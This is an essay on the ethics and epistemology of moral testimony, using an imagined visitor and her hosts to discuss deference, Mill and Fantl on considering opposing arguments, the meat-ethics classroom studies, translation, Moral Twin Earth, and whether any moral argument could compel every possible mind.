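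The person one defers to need not be an expert in a strong sense, either. Fileva points out that it is enough to have good reason to think someone more reliable than oneself, and that most people know somebody like that. Sreenivasan adds that even if everyone could in principle learn every moral truth, some people would have learned more of them by now. Almost everybody thinks that children should defer to their elders on moral questions, and it would be strange if the elders lost their whole advantage on the day the children grew up. You have no good reason to think the stranger on the platform more reliable than you are, which may explain much of why believing her seems odd. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the general suspicion of moral deference to a suspicion of deferring to someone who is no better placed than oneself.

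Still, coming round to an adviser's view is weaker evidence of her wisdom than it seems, because people also come round to advisers who are merely persuasive. The hosts should give more weight to the cases in which they still agreed with the visitor months later, after the quarrel had cooled and she was no longer there to press her point. Another problem is that people whose moral outlook is badly mistaken most need advice, but they are often the worst at choosing an adviser because they judge candidates by that outlook. The inquisitor's pupil, for example, will test candidates against what he has learned and pick another inquisitor.

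The visitor's record on village quarrels may therefore justify the hosts in taking her word about the nursing, but not about killing frail parents.

### People who know what an injustice is like

Some speakers have a claim to be believed even without a record of good judgement. Laurence Thomas argues in "Moral Deference" that people who have suffered injustice as members of a group with low social standing are owed a presumption in favour of their account of what it is like. Others must not dismiss the account just because it differs from what they would have imagined.

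Suppose that only daughters do the nursing in the hosts' village. The youngest daughter says she is hurt most by hearing her brothers praise her gift for nursing, because nobody ever asked whether she wanted to do it. Her brothers meant the praise kindly and can't see the harm in it. On Thomas's view, they should start by accepting that it hurts in the way she says, and doubt it only if they have a good reason. Being unable to imagine the hurt isn't a good reason, since they have never been in her position.

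In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams (2022) extend this sort of deference to moral claims. In their example, a nonbinary person tells a restaurant owner that it is harmful to mark an all-gender bathroom with a picture of a mermaid or an alien, and that he should take the sign down. Pearlman and Williams argue that the owner has a duty to defer, though other considerations can override it. One reason is that members of a marginalised group usually have relevant information about their own experience that outsiders lack. This makes the deference impure, so Hills could accept much of it without giving up her objection to pure deference.

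They also distinguish believing what someone says from acting on it. A man whose colleagues tell him not to comment on women's appearance can stop doing so while remaining unconvinced that such comments are always wrong. The duty to act on another's word has exceptions. Someone who has learned from a woman not to touch women without explicit consent may still grab one who is about to fall off a cliff.

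Knowing what an injury is like does not settle what should be done about it. If the daughter says that her brothers should lose their share of the house, her experience is relevant because it shows how much the arrangement has hurt her. But the brothers' children live in the house, and she has no special knowledge of how losing it would affect them. Another daughter may say that nursing her father is the best thing she has ever done. The presumption covers what each woman says about her own life, but it can't make both of them right if they disagree about whether the village should keep the custom.

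It gives little support to the visitor's view of frail parents either. She has never been frail, so in that dispute the presumption favours the old man. If he says that his life is slow and painful but that he enjoys his mornings, she shouldn't tell him that he must be miserable.

### Between deferring and ignoring

Someone who thinks moral deference is bad might conclude that he may disregard the visitor's opinion and consider only her reasons. Hills argued for something close to this in 2010. She thinks another person's disagreement may be evidence that you are wrong but can't explain *why*, so people who aim at moral understanding should not revise their moral beliefs because of it.

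Fritz replies that this confuses three different responses to disagreement. You can become less confident, suspend judgement, or switch to the other person's view because she holds it, and only the last is deference. To show that becoming less confident is harmless, he imagines two people, Ephraim and Wanda, who both form their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons. Wanda also becomes slightly less confident when she learns that most people who have thought about a question for longer than she has reject her answer, provided that she can still keep her belief. She understands the belief as well as Ephraim does, since she can explain it, apply it to new cases and act on it for the right reasons just as well as he can.

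While she suspends judgement, she can't understand why the act is wrong, since that requires believing that it is. But people also suspend judgement when an argument is complicated and they need more time, and Hills doesn't object to that. Fritz points out that anyone who wants moral understanding should also want to avoid the false appearance of it. Someone who can fluently explain why something is wrong when it isn't has only that appearance, and he can take other people's disagreement as a warning that this may be so. Howell's worries don't apply either, because someone who becomes less sure of a belief hasn't added one that fits badly with the rest. So the hosts can think it a poor idea to adopt the visitor's view of the nursing on her word, and still stop defending the arrangement and talk to the daughter.

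People also often learn from others in a way that falls between simple deference and working everything out alone. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, calls testimony *predominantly deferential* when the hearer's earlier thinking plays only a small part in explaining and justifying the new belief, and *cooperative* when it plays a significant part. In one example, Sascha thinks it wrong to eat intelligent creatures and knows why he thinks so. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him that he shouldn't eat them because they're really smart. In another, a girl knows that she mustn't hit her sister because it would hurt her, but has never thought about her brother's pain. When she hits him, her mother tells her that this is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Boyd holds that both gain moral understanding from testimony, because they can fit what they hear into reasons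 they already grasp.

Fileva would object that if someone holds a belief because she sees the reasons for it, the belief no longer depends on anyone's word, even if someone's word first led her to it. Boyd answers that if the girl came to distrust her mother as a moral adviser, she would lose the belief and her understanding with it. This seems unlikely, since her brother is crying in front of her and she already knows why making her sister cry is wrong. The cuttlefish case supports Boyd better, because Sascha still needs his sister's word that cuttlefish are intelligent, though that is a non-moral fact.

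The visitor might help the hosts as the mother helped the girl. Suppose the visitor says, "You would never leave all the ploughing to one son." If the hosts already know why that would be unfair, they can see that the same reason applies to the nursing, and it no longer matters whether she is a good judge.

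## What is gained by considering another's moral argument, and when may one decline?

It is a little puzzling that the visitor's good record on village quarrels should stop mattering once she has compared the nursing to the ploughing. The record gave the hosts a reason to believe her before she made the comparison, and it has not changed since.

### How an argument can replace trust in the speaker

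*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares two pairs of speakers. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Each tells Arthur something surprising about rocks, and Arthur sensibly believes Barry and doubts Charles. But if both then make full technical cases that Arthur finds equally good, he has at most slightly more reason to believe Barry. In the second pair, David gives a strong argument about physics and Ernie a weak one. When Arthur learns that they have the same credentials, he still has much more reason to believe David. So hearing an argument is useful even when the speaker's expertise is known, but that expertise adds little once the argument is fully known.

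Yudkowsky explains this with a chain from truth to argument to expert belief. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who encounter them tend to believe the claim. When Arthur hears only that an expert believes something, he can infer that there is probably a good argument for it, and so that it is probably true. Once he knows the argument, he no longer needs the expert's belief as a sign that it exists. The argument then *screens off* the belief, which means the belief is irrelevant to the conclusion for anyone who knows the argument.

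His example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When it is on, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent, but someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, even after learning that it is night.

Suppose there are a hundred moral claims, fifty true and fifty false, so the hosts should start out 50 per cent confident of each. Good arguments exist for 80 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones, since a good argument can have a false conclusion, just as good evidence can point to an innocent person. An expert believes 90 per cent of the claims that have a good argument and 10 per cent of those that don't.

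| What the hosts learn about a claim | True claims that fit | False claims that fit | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert believes it | 37 | 13 | 74% |
| There is a good argument for it | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| There is a good argument, and the expert believes it | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| There is a good argument, but the expert doesn't believe it | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| There is no good argument, but the expert believes it | 1 | 4 | 20% |

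The expert's belief on its own raises the hosts' confidence from 50 to 74 per cent. But once they have a good argument, their confidence is 80 per cent whether or not she believes the claim, because she accepts nine-tenths of both the true and the false claims that have good arguments.

This works only if the hosts can tell a good argument from a bad one. Yudkowsky says that to people who can't, technical arguments are just impressive noises, and whether to believe them depends on who is making them.

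The argument must also contain all the speaker's grounds. In the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*, one reader objected that it rarely does, because the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. Suppose the expert has heard objections that the hosts haven't. Among the claims with good arguments, she now believes 95 per cent of the true ones but 70 per cent of the false ones. If she believes a claim, the hosts' confidence should rise from 80 to 84 per cent, and if she doesn't, it should fall to 40. When an expert knows an argument and still rejects its conclusion, it is therefore well worth asking her why.

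Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can do without authority completely, because good authorities are more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and it can take thirty years' experience to judge how strong a step in an argument is. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he says "algebra trumps authority" about a mistake he once found in one of Jaynes's books.

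Moral arguments are harder to check step by step than algebra, and people often can't state all their grounds. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient has agreed to an operation only to please his family, without being able to say how she can tell. Her colleagues should still give her judgement some weight, even after hearing the few reasons she can put into words.

By contrast, if the visitor's belief about frail parents came only from her upbringing and not from an argument, it is poor evidence that a good argument for it exists. She might still give a good one later. Someone can therefore reasonably give almost no weight to another person's moral judgement and still have a reason to consider her argument.

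### Correcting mistakes and understanding one's own view

John Stuart Mill gives the best-known account of what people gain from hearing views they reject. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that silencing an opinion robs its opponents even more than its holders. If the opinion is right, its opponents lose the chance to exchange error for truth. If it is wrong, they lose the clearer and livelier grasp of the truth that comes from its "collision with error".

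Mill observes that everybody admits to being fallible, but few people take precautions against it. They trust whatever the people around them believe, and don't worry that they ended up among those people by accident. He says the same causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. He thinks human judgement is worth relying on because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience alone isn't enough, because the meaning of most facts isn't clear until someone comments on them. The hosts, for example, had watched daughters do all the nursing for generations before a visitor compared it to ploughing.

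A defender of censorship might say that governments and individuals have to act on their best judgement, although it is fallible, and that this includes suppressing opinions they think dangerous. Mill answers that presuming an opinion is true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming its truth in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. This is a good reply to censors, but the hosts aren't proposing to silence the visitor. She can be free to speak without any particular host having to listen.

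Fantl (2018), in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, supplies the missing step in Mill's argument, though he later rejects the conclusion. Free expression helps people find the truth only if somebody listens, so there is as much reason to engage with opposing arguments as to permit them. A society may need to engage with them, but it is less clear that every member must. A village gains most of what Mill promises if a few careful people hear the visitor out and tell the others what they learned.

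Mill also thinks that listening improves beliefs that were already true. He writes that someone who "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", and that if he can't refute the reasons on the other side, he has no ground for preferring either opinion. This claims too much, because a woman who has never heard anybody defend slavery has excellent grounds for condemning it if she knows what it does to slaves. But she may not know how far those grounds extend. Suppose that two of the hosts agree that killing the old man would be murder, and the visitor asks them about an old woman who begs to die. One host says that killing her would be just as wrong, because life is sacred. The other isn't sure, because he objected to killing the old man on the ground that the old man wants to live. They are no less certain about the old man, but each now understands his own view better, and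 they have found out that they disagree.

For these purposes, it doesn't matter who or what the speaker is. Mill mentions that the Catholic Church, before declaring someone a saint, listens to a "devil's advocate", whose job is to say everything that can be said against the candidate. The advocate doesn't have to believe any of it. If a parrot had picked up the remark about ploughing from a former owner, the hosts could have learned just as much about the nursing from the parrot.

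### Facts, interests and respect

People often learn something from considering an argument even when they reject its conclusion. While arguing for something dreadful, the visitor may point out a fact that nobody in the village had thought about, such as that a grown daughter has given up her trade to nurse her father. A fact like this can come from a person, a logbook or a thermometer. The hosts can also learn of an overlooked interest from a being that isn't a person, as when a baby cries or a dog limps. But interests that depend on somebody's own plans and values, like those of the woman in the cold house, often go unnoticed unless she can speak for herself.

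Another reason to listen is that dismissing a speaker out of prejudice may wrong her. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes "testimonial injustice", in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. One of her examples is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, who tells the truth to a white jury that won't believe him. The jury wrongs him by convicting him despite his innocence, and Fricker thinks it also wrongs him as someone who knows things and can tell them to others.

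Fricker's account is about believing people, which is slightly different from considering their arguments. If the hosts have good reasons to distrust the visitor's moral judgement, they do her no injustice by declining to take her word. But that distrust doesn't excuse them for ignoring an argument they can check. If a notorious liar points out that a shopkeeper has added up a bill wrongly, the shopkeeper treats him unfairly by refusing to look at the bill because of who complained. Only a person can be wronged in this way, since only a person offers reasons of her own.

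Fantl describes a related argument, which he also rejects, that people have a right to pass on what they know because they are agents. If everybody ignores someone, they seem to have wronged her. Fantl notes that this may put an obligation on the group and not on each person in it.

Finally, people who disagree may still have to live together, and they need terms that both sides can keep. Fantl says that one might follow the political philosopher John Rawls and hold that it is legitimate to impose laws on people only if they had a chance to influence those laws. The visitor is staying for a year. If the hosts ask why she leaves the room at feasts, she may tell them that she finds it shameful to watch sons spoon food into their fathers' mouths. Without agreeing on whether it is shameful, the hosts can seat her at the other end of the table, and she can promise to keep away from the old man's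 house. The villagers also have to live with the river, but they can only build a wall against it, because this benefit requires a being that can understand an arrangement and keep to it.

### Do moral arguments change what people do?

The gains described so far are mostly in what people believe and understand. There is some evidence that they may not change what people do, which would be disappointing. In a series of studies, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors in matters such as answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. Ethics professors are much more likely to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they report eating it about as often.

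Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether ordinary teaching changes what students do. They studied four large introductory philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students in total. About half the discussion groups spent a week on the ethics of eating meat. The students read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that people's enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms, discussed it for fifty minutes, and could also watch a short film. The other groups did the same with an article by Peter Singer on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who had discussed meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

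He was wrong. In the groups that discussed meat, the share of meal-sized purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the other groups it stayed at 52 per cent. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

Several things might explain this besides the argument. The teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were all vegetarians, and some told their students so. A third of the students in those groups said they had watched the whole film, which shows conditions on factory farms. The study also wasn't fully randomised. In the spring, the researchers used the enrolment system to sort most students into groups more or less at random, but they couldn't do this in the autumn, when the assignment was, in their words, "more haphazard". In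 another part of the study, they gave students ten-dollar vouchers for a campus restaurant, and only 10 per cent of each set bought a meal without meat. Two-thirds of the vouchers went unused, though, so this part could easily have missed a small effect.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) tried to separate some of these influences in a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. This time, all the students in three classes read and discussed Rachels's article, but only half the groups watched the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers compared these students' purchases with those of 226 students who weren't taking any of the courses.

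| Group | Share of purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before and after | Share of all purchases with meat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: discussed meat | 52%, then 45% | 28%, then 25% |
| 2020: discussed charity | 52%, then 52% | 28%, then 29% |
| 2021: discussed meat, with film | 51%, then 37% | 30%, then 21% |
| 2021: discussed meat, no film | 50%, then 47% | 30%, then 25% |
| 2021: not taking the courses | 52%, then 53% | 31%, then 30% |

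Students whose teaching assistants ate meat cut down on it about as much as those whose assistants were vegetarian. The film had no detectable effect on what students said they believed. Its effect on what they bought is harder to judge, because the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they had taught. Without the film, the fall across all purchases was only just statistically significant, and the fall among the larger purchases wasn't significant. The students in the comparison group hadn't chosen to take a philosophy course that term, so they may have differed from the others in relevant ways.

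Very few students, if any, became vegetarians, and opinion had a surprisingly weak connection with behaviour. Among students in the follow-up, those who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical bought meat in 20 per cent of their purchases after the discussion, compared with 26 per cent for those who didn't agree. The effect may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment at Occidental College, where economics students learned about the effects of meat on the climate and on their health. The share of their purchases containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then rose most of the way back by the end of the year.

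The follow-up also contains some evidence of social pressure. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Five per cent did so in one group and 79 per cent in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would take the pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

An hour or so of moral discussion seems able to change what some people do for some weeks, at least on a subject where many of them were already half persuaded. The studies don't show how much of the change came from seeing that the argument was good. They also weren't meant to show that it was good, and a skilful teacher might have changed the students' behaviour just as much with a bad one.

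### Arguments one can't refute but knows to be wrong

One reason not to listen to a bad argument is that it might persuade you, and Fantl has made the most thorough case for declining on that ground. He begins with a 2016 lecture in which the philosopher Richard Swinburne argued that homosexual acts are morally wrong. Many of Swinburne's defenders complained that his critics had expressed outrage and hadn't engaged with his arguments. The complaint reflects a popular ideal, which Fantl finds in a speech by Barack Obama, that you should engage with an argument whether or not you can see what is wrong with it. If you can, you should say so, and if you can't, you might learn something from it.

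Fantl thinks that this ideal leaves out a common situation, in which you can't find the flaw in an argument but know that there is one. If a friend shows you a proof that 1 equals 0 and each line looks fine, you remain certain that 1 doesn't equal 0. When a magician takes a rabbit out of a hat that looked empty, you don't conclude that the rabbit came from nowhere. Fantl argues that the same can be true of controversial questions in ethics, politics and religion. If you have strong enough support for a belief, you can often still know that it is true even when you can't fault an argument against it.

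Fantl sets three requirements for being open-minded towards an argument, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. Your feelings must not dispose you against being persuaded, you must not be disposed to break the rules of fair discussion, and you must be willing to be significantly persuaded if you spend a good deal of time on the argument, find the steps compelling and can't find a flaw. Most of his case depends on the last requirement. Fantl's *Precis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* applies it to the belief that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. Someone who knows this shouldn't be willing to lose confidence in it because of an argument that Oswald was acting under orders, even if every step seems right to them. Otherwise, they would be willing to move away from the truth because of an argument whose conclusion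 they know to be false.

On this view, the hosts can know that killing the old man would be wrong, and therefore that any argument for killing him is flawed, without first finding the flaw. Fantl adds that being an amateur can help. If someone who knows no statistics can't fault a statistical argument, that is very little evidence that the argument is good, because he couldn't have faulted it even if it were bad. So he can keep the belief it challenges, as long as that belief rests on grounds he is good at judging. The hosts may be much worse than the visitor at arguing abstractly about the value of a declining life, but they have known the old man for decades and can see that he wants to live.

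Fantl thinks that the hosts should sometimes listen politely with their minds made up, for example to correct a simple mistake, to object to demeaning speech or to show solidarity with the people it demeans. But in many ordinary situations he thinks they shouldn't engage at all. If they pretend to be persuadable, they are being insincere, and if they don't pretend, they risk being disrespectful or achieving nothing.

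The trouble is that people who are wrong also think they know. Mill points out that the court that condemned Socrates for impiety and corrupting the young probably believed in good faith that he was guilty. Fantl can answer, much as Setiya could about disagreement, that his advice is for people who know, and that Socrates's judges didn't. But the judges would have thought they were following it. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, also questions whether being an amateur makes it easier for knowledge to survive in this way, and asks whether there is a better conception of open-mindedness than Fantl's. It seems possible to be open-minded in another sense, by continuing to think about an argument that one can neither refute nor accept, in case one finds the mistake later.

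Fantl's advice also looks better when wrongly dismissing an argument would do little harm, or much less harm than wrongly accepting it. If the hosts wrongly reject the visitor's argument for killing the old man, he lives longer than he should have, in a way he prefers, but if they wrongly accept it, he dies. The nursing case is the reverse. If they dismiss her argument and she is right, the youngest daughter loses years of her life, whereas if they accept it and she is wrong, some brothers do a little nursing that they didn't strictly owe.

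### Good talkers and chosen evidence

A person can have reason to distrust a convincing argument without claiming to know that its conclusion is false. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) recalls a friend who complained that the people he was trying to hire lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that you should accept the conclusion of a valid argument, however unwelcome it is. Alexander nodded, but later decided that this would be a terrible idea. He thinks he could out-argue most uneducated people, presumably for false conclusions as well as true ones.

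He has also been on the other side of such arguments. When he was younger, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's ancient history, which scholars reject, and found it obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to them. He concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worth nothing in this field, and that he should stop acting on it and defer to the experts. The title comes from the psychologists' term for when animals or people stop trying to escape from something because their earlier attempts failed.

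Alexander's reaction makes sense if one considers how often a speaker's case would look good even though its conclusion was false. Suppose the visitor is so persuasive that her case looks good to the hosts 95 per cent of the time when her claim is true and 90 per cent of the time when it is false. If she defends a hundred true claims and a hundred false ones, 185 of her cases will look good to them, and 95 of those will be for true claims. So if they began 50 per cent confident of a claim, a case that looks good should raise their confidence to about 51 per cent. If they began at 1 per cent, as with the killing of the old man, it should raise their confidence to about 1.06 per cent.

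They would learn more from her failures. She will make a poor case for only five of the true claims and ten of the false ones, so if she makes a poor case for a claim, their confidence in it should fall from 50 to 33 per cent.

In the earlier example, a good argument took the hosts from 50 to 80 per cent, but they could tell which arguments were good. Here they can tell only which arguments look good to them, and nearly all of this speaker's do. So they should often be more impressed by a decent argument from someone who argues badly than by one from this speaker.

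Speakers don't need to argue well if they can choose what their hearers see. Suppose the visitor tells the hosts about ten old people at home who begged for death, and every story is true. If she knows a thousand old people, she could probably have found ten such stories whether most of them longed to die or hardly any did. The stories would then be almost no evidence about old people in general, though each would be good evidence about the person in it. The hosts should ask how she picked these ten and what the other 990 said. Speakers select their arguments in a similar way. Someone who has defended the same view in many villages will have dropped the arguments that people found easy to answer.

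These are reasons to discount a persuasive case from a skilled or one-sided speaker, but they may not be reasons to ignore *arguments*. Readers of Yudkowsky's post *Argument Screens Off Authority* have disagreed about whether people more often give authority too much credit or too little. One commenter, replying to the objection about unstated grounds, says that people tend to give it too much when they could partly check the argument themselves. A reader writing in 2024 thinks that many now give it too little. He says that popular cranks explain themselves better than most experts, and that their audiences wrongly believe they know enough to follow the technical points. He adds that a single flaw can ruin an argument, and that someone who checks only part of it may miss the flaw.

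Both mistakes surely happen, and the hosts can guard against the second without giving up on arguments. The figures for the skilled persuader apply to people who listen to her once and decide on the spot. If the hosts write her argument down, go through it the next day without her, and ask somebody equally clever to attack it, she will find it much harder to make a false claim look good nine times out of ten. The subject of the argument also matters, because the hosts can see for themselves how tired the daughter is, whereas Alexander had no way of checking Velikovsky's dates.

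Complete helplessness would also have a drawback. Somebody who grew up among slave owners and had learned to distrust every clever argument for an unfamiliar conclusion would have distrusted the arguments against slavery. Telling him to trust the experts wouldn't have helped if the most respected people he knew owned slaves.

### Considering, answering and being moved

When the visitor complains that the hosts "won't listen", she may want any of three things from them. They *consider* her argument if they follow its steps and ask whether the premises are true and support the conclusion. They *answer* it if they respond to her by agreeing, objecting or telling her why they won't discuss it. They are *moved* by it if it changes how confident they are or what they do.

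People can do any one of these without the others. A woman can consider a dead philosopher's argument although there is nobody to answer. A host who has already heard six times why the old man should be killed can answer, "He wants to live, and we have been through this," without considering the argument again. Some of the students who pledged to give up meat for a day may have been moved by seeing a classmate stand up, without ever considering Rachels's argument.

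Much of the dispute between Mill and Fantl is easier to settle if one separates considering an argument from being willing to be moved by it. Most of what Mill values comes from considering an argument. Fantl's central objection is to being willing to be moved by an argument that one knows to be misleading. The hosts can agree with him about that and still go through the visitor's argument to find out which premise they reject and why. He would warn them that this may be insincere, but they can avoid insincerity by telling her at the start that they won't change their minds about killing the old man and would like to understand why she holds her view. She may find that insulting, or prefer it to being humoured.

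The reasons for declining are different in each case. Considering an argument takes time and skill, so the hosts may decline if they have already examined it carefully, if they can't judge it and know nobody who can, or if they have to deal with an emergency such as a fire. They may also decline to discuss it in front of the old man, who shouldn't have to sit through a debate about whether his son may kill him. None of these reasons shows that the argument is bad. Answering the visitor usually takes much less time and skill, and a host who has no time to consider her argument can at least tell her so, or send her to a neighbour who has time. Whether the argument should move the hosts depends on how likely they were to meet one that looked this good if its conclusion were false, not on courtesy.

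Deciding to stop considering one argument also doesn't extend to everything else that person may say. If the visitor comes back the next morning and tells them that the old man's new medicine is making him ill, they should look at the bottle.

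## Can moral arguments work between very different minds?

The visitor's remark about the medicine can help the hosts only because they share so much with her. She and the hosts all think medicine should make people better, and they all know what a sick man looks like. Suppose they learn that her species evolved on another planet. She still speaks fluently, keeps her promises and gives reasons. This reassures one of the hosts, who says that if they can talk to her at all, she must be enough like them for moral arguments to work.

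### What translation takes for granted

An argument by the American philosopher Donald Davidson seems to support this host. In the 1970s, Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a foreign language without a dictionary or an interpreter. Suppose the host travels to the visitor's planet, where people say "mavi" whenever it starts to rain. He wants to conclude that "mavi" means "it's raining", but this follows only if they believe that it's raining. If they could be wrong about the weather, "mavi" might instead mean "the sun is out". So he can't tell what their words mean without knowing what they believe, which he can't find out until he understands their words.

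Davidson's solution is to assume that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right, by the translator's own standards, and to look for meanings that make them so. He thought this assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity, was necessary rather than generous. If every translation made a speaker's remarks mostly false and absurd, we would have no reason to think that he was saying anything. Someone must also have true beliefs about a subject to be mistaken about it. A man who says that whales are fish is wrong about whales, but if he also says that they have wheels and run on petrol, he is probably talking about something else.

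Davidson thought the same about values. He wrote in 1970 that a translator will try to find the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Later he argued that people have to match another person's values with their own, but only in enough cases to make sense of the remaining differences.

That leaves room for terrible differences. If the host can identify ten thousand of the aliens' beliefs and agrees with 9,900 of them, the other hundred could all be about whom one may kill. To translate their language, he relies mostly on agreement about things like rain, stones and arithmetic, but he needs some moral agreement to translate a moral word. If the aliens call theft and broken promises "dath", feel guilty about doing what is dath, and scold others for it, he can translate the word as "wrong", even if they also call nursing a frail parent dath. If they use the word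 only for nursing the frail, and nobody feels guilty or scolds anyone, "unlucky" might be a better guess.

Some philosophers think that even Davidson asks for too much agreement. Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that a translator should interpret a speaker's beliefs and desires as connected in a familiar way, even if that means attributing many false beliefs to the speaker. For example, people who have never met a traveller from across the sea may well believe that the sea has no other side, and a good translator will attribute that belief to them even though it is false. On this view, the host should expect the aliens to have whatever moral beliefs would be natural for creatures with their instincts and history, and those may be very different from his own.

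### Moral Twin Earth

The host has translated "dath" based on the role it plays in the aliens' lives. But on some theories, two words can play the same role and still refer to different things. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used this possibility to attack a form of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

Their target was Richard Boyd, who had argued that moral words get their reference as words like "water" do. People used the word "water" for centuries without knowing any chemistry. It referred to H₂O all along, because H₂O was what caused them to use it as they did. Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. When the people there call it "water", they aren't disagreeing with us, because their word refers to their liquid. Boyd thought that "right"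 similarly refers to whatever property governs people's use of it over time. Horgan and Timmons's objection goes roughly as follows, with a surgeon added as an illustration:

1. Suppose that what governs the use of "right" on Earth is a matter of consequences, roughly whether an act does the most good.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use a word "right" to decide what to do and to praise and blame each other. They feel guilt more readily than we do, and sympathy less. What governs their use of the word is whether an act keeps to certain rules.
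3. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth person for his organs. After careful thought, someone from Earth says that this would be right, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says that it wouldn't.
4. On Boyd's theory, the first has said that the killing would do the most good, and the second has said that it would break the rules. Both statements could be true.
5. So the two don't disagree, any more than people disagree about water with the people of Putnam's Twin Earth.
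6. But they clearly do disagree. So Boyd's theory is wrong about the word "right".

Realists have answered in several ways. Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that step 6 isn't evidence about meaning, because linguists learn what words mean from competent speakers, and nobody is a competent speaker of a language from an imaginary planet. Her argument may protect Boyd's theory of meaning, but it doesn't resolve the practical conflict, since the surgeon will still either kill the man or not.

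Another reply is that the two words do refer to different properties, but the people using them can still disagree. If one dinner guest says "let's open the window" and another says "let's keep it shut", they disagree about what to do, even though neither has stated a fact that the other denies. In 2013, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell added that people can also disagree about how to use a word, as when two people who know everything about a racehorse argue over whether it is an athlete.

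Other realists try to show that both words refer to the same property. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, suggested that some properties are easier to refer to because they mark deeper divisions in the world. The word "gold" can refer to gold even among people who often apply it to pyrite. If rightness is like this, both communities could be talking about it, with at least one of them often mistaken. Ralph Wedgwood reached a similar conclusion. He argued that a moral word's role in deciding what to do fixes its reference on any planet. These replies preserve the disagreement, but they assume that one property suits both communities, which someone persuaded by the story will doubt.

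The explanation about the window is enough for a person who wants to argue with a stranger, because two speakers can have a real dispute, and give each other reasons, even if their moral words don't have the same reference. Whether the words share a reference matters more for testimony. If the visitor's "wrong" and the hosts' "wrong" refer to the same thing, her verdicts could be evidence about it. Otherwise, her claim that killing the old man isn't wrong is evidence only about whatever *her* word refers to.

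### What binds every rational being

Immanuel Kant would have told the hosts that the visitor's species makes no difference. Near the start of his *Groundwork* (1785), he says that the command not to lie applies to all rational beings, not only humans. He took the possibility of nonhuman rational beings seriously. In a later book on anthropology, he imagines creatures on another planet who can only think aloud, and wonders how they could live together in peace unless they were all as pure as angels.

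A law based on sympathy wouldn't bind a creature that had none, so Kant tries to base morality on what acting for reasons involves. In Christine Korsgaard's 1996 version of his argument, people who act for a reason treat their goals as worth pursuing. Since those goals are worth pursuing only because they have chosen them, they must also value their own capacity to choose. Other people have this capacity too, so they must value it in others.

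The last step is the hardest to defend. In a 2009 paper, Sharon Street discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", including a version of the emperor Caligula, taken from Allan Gibbard, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the non-moral facts, and none of his values conflict. He may well value his capacity to choose, but he values it because it is *his*. Korsgaard would answer that reasons are public, so when a victim cries out, Caligula can't help hearing the cry as a reason to stop. But it seems possible that he hears it as a reason for the victim to struggle and for himself to tighten the ropes.

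Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values, so she accepts that Caligula has no reason to stop. Many people find this intolerable, but everybody else still has excellent reasons to lock him up. This imagined Caligula is also much more coherent than any real tyrant. The historical Caligula presumably cared about a sister, or about his reputation, and a courtier could have appealed to that in an argument.

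The claim that a moral law *binds* every rational being differs from the claim that some argument would *persuade* every rational being. Kant could say that the moral law binds Caligula even if no one can get him to see it. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Yudkowsky, 2008) disputes the claim about persuasion. A claim about every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, so Yudkowsky thinks that for any argument, there is probably some possible mind that rejects it.

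Counting possible minds proves little by itself. The claim that every one of these minds can be specified in a trillion bits has just as many chances to be false, yet it is true by definition. Yudkowsky has a better, mechanical argument that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds". Suppose that a mind accepts an argument when a certain transistor puts out +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and changes the output to −3, and nothing in the argument could prevent this.

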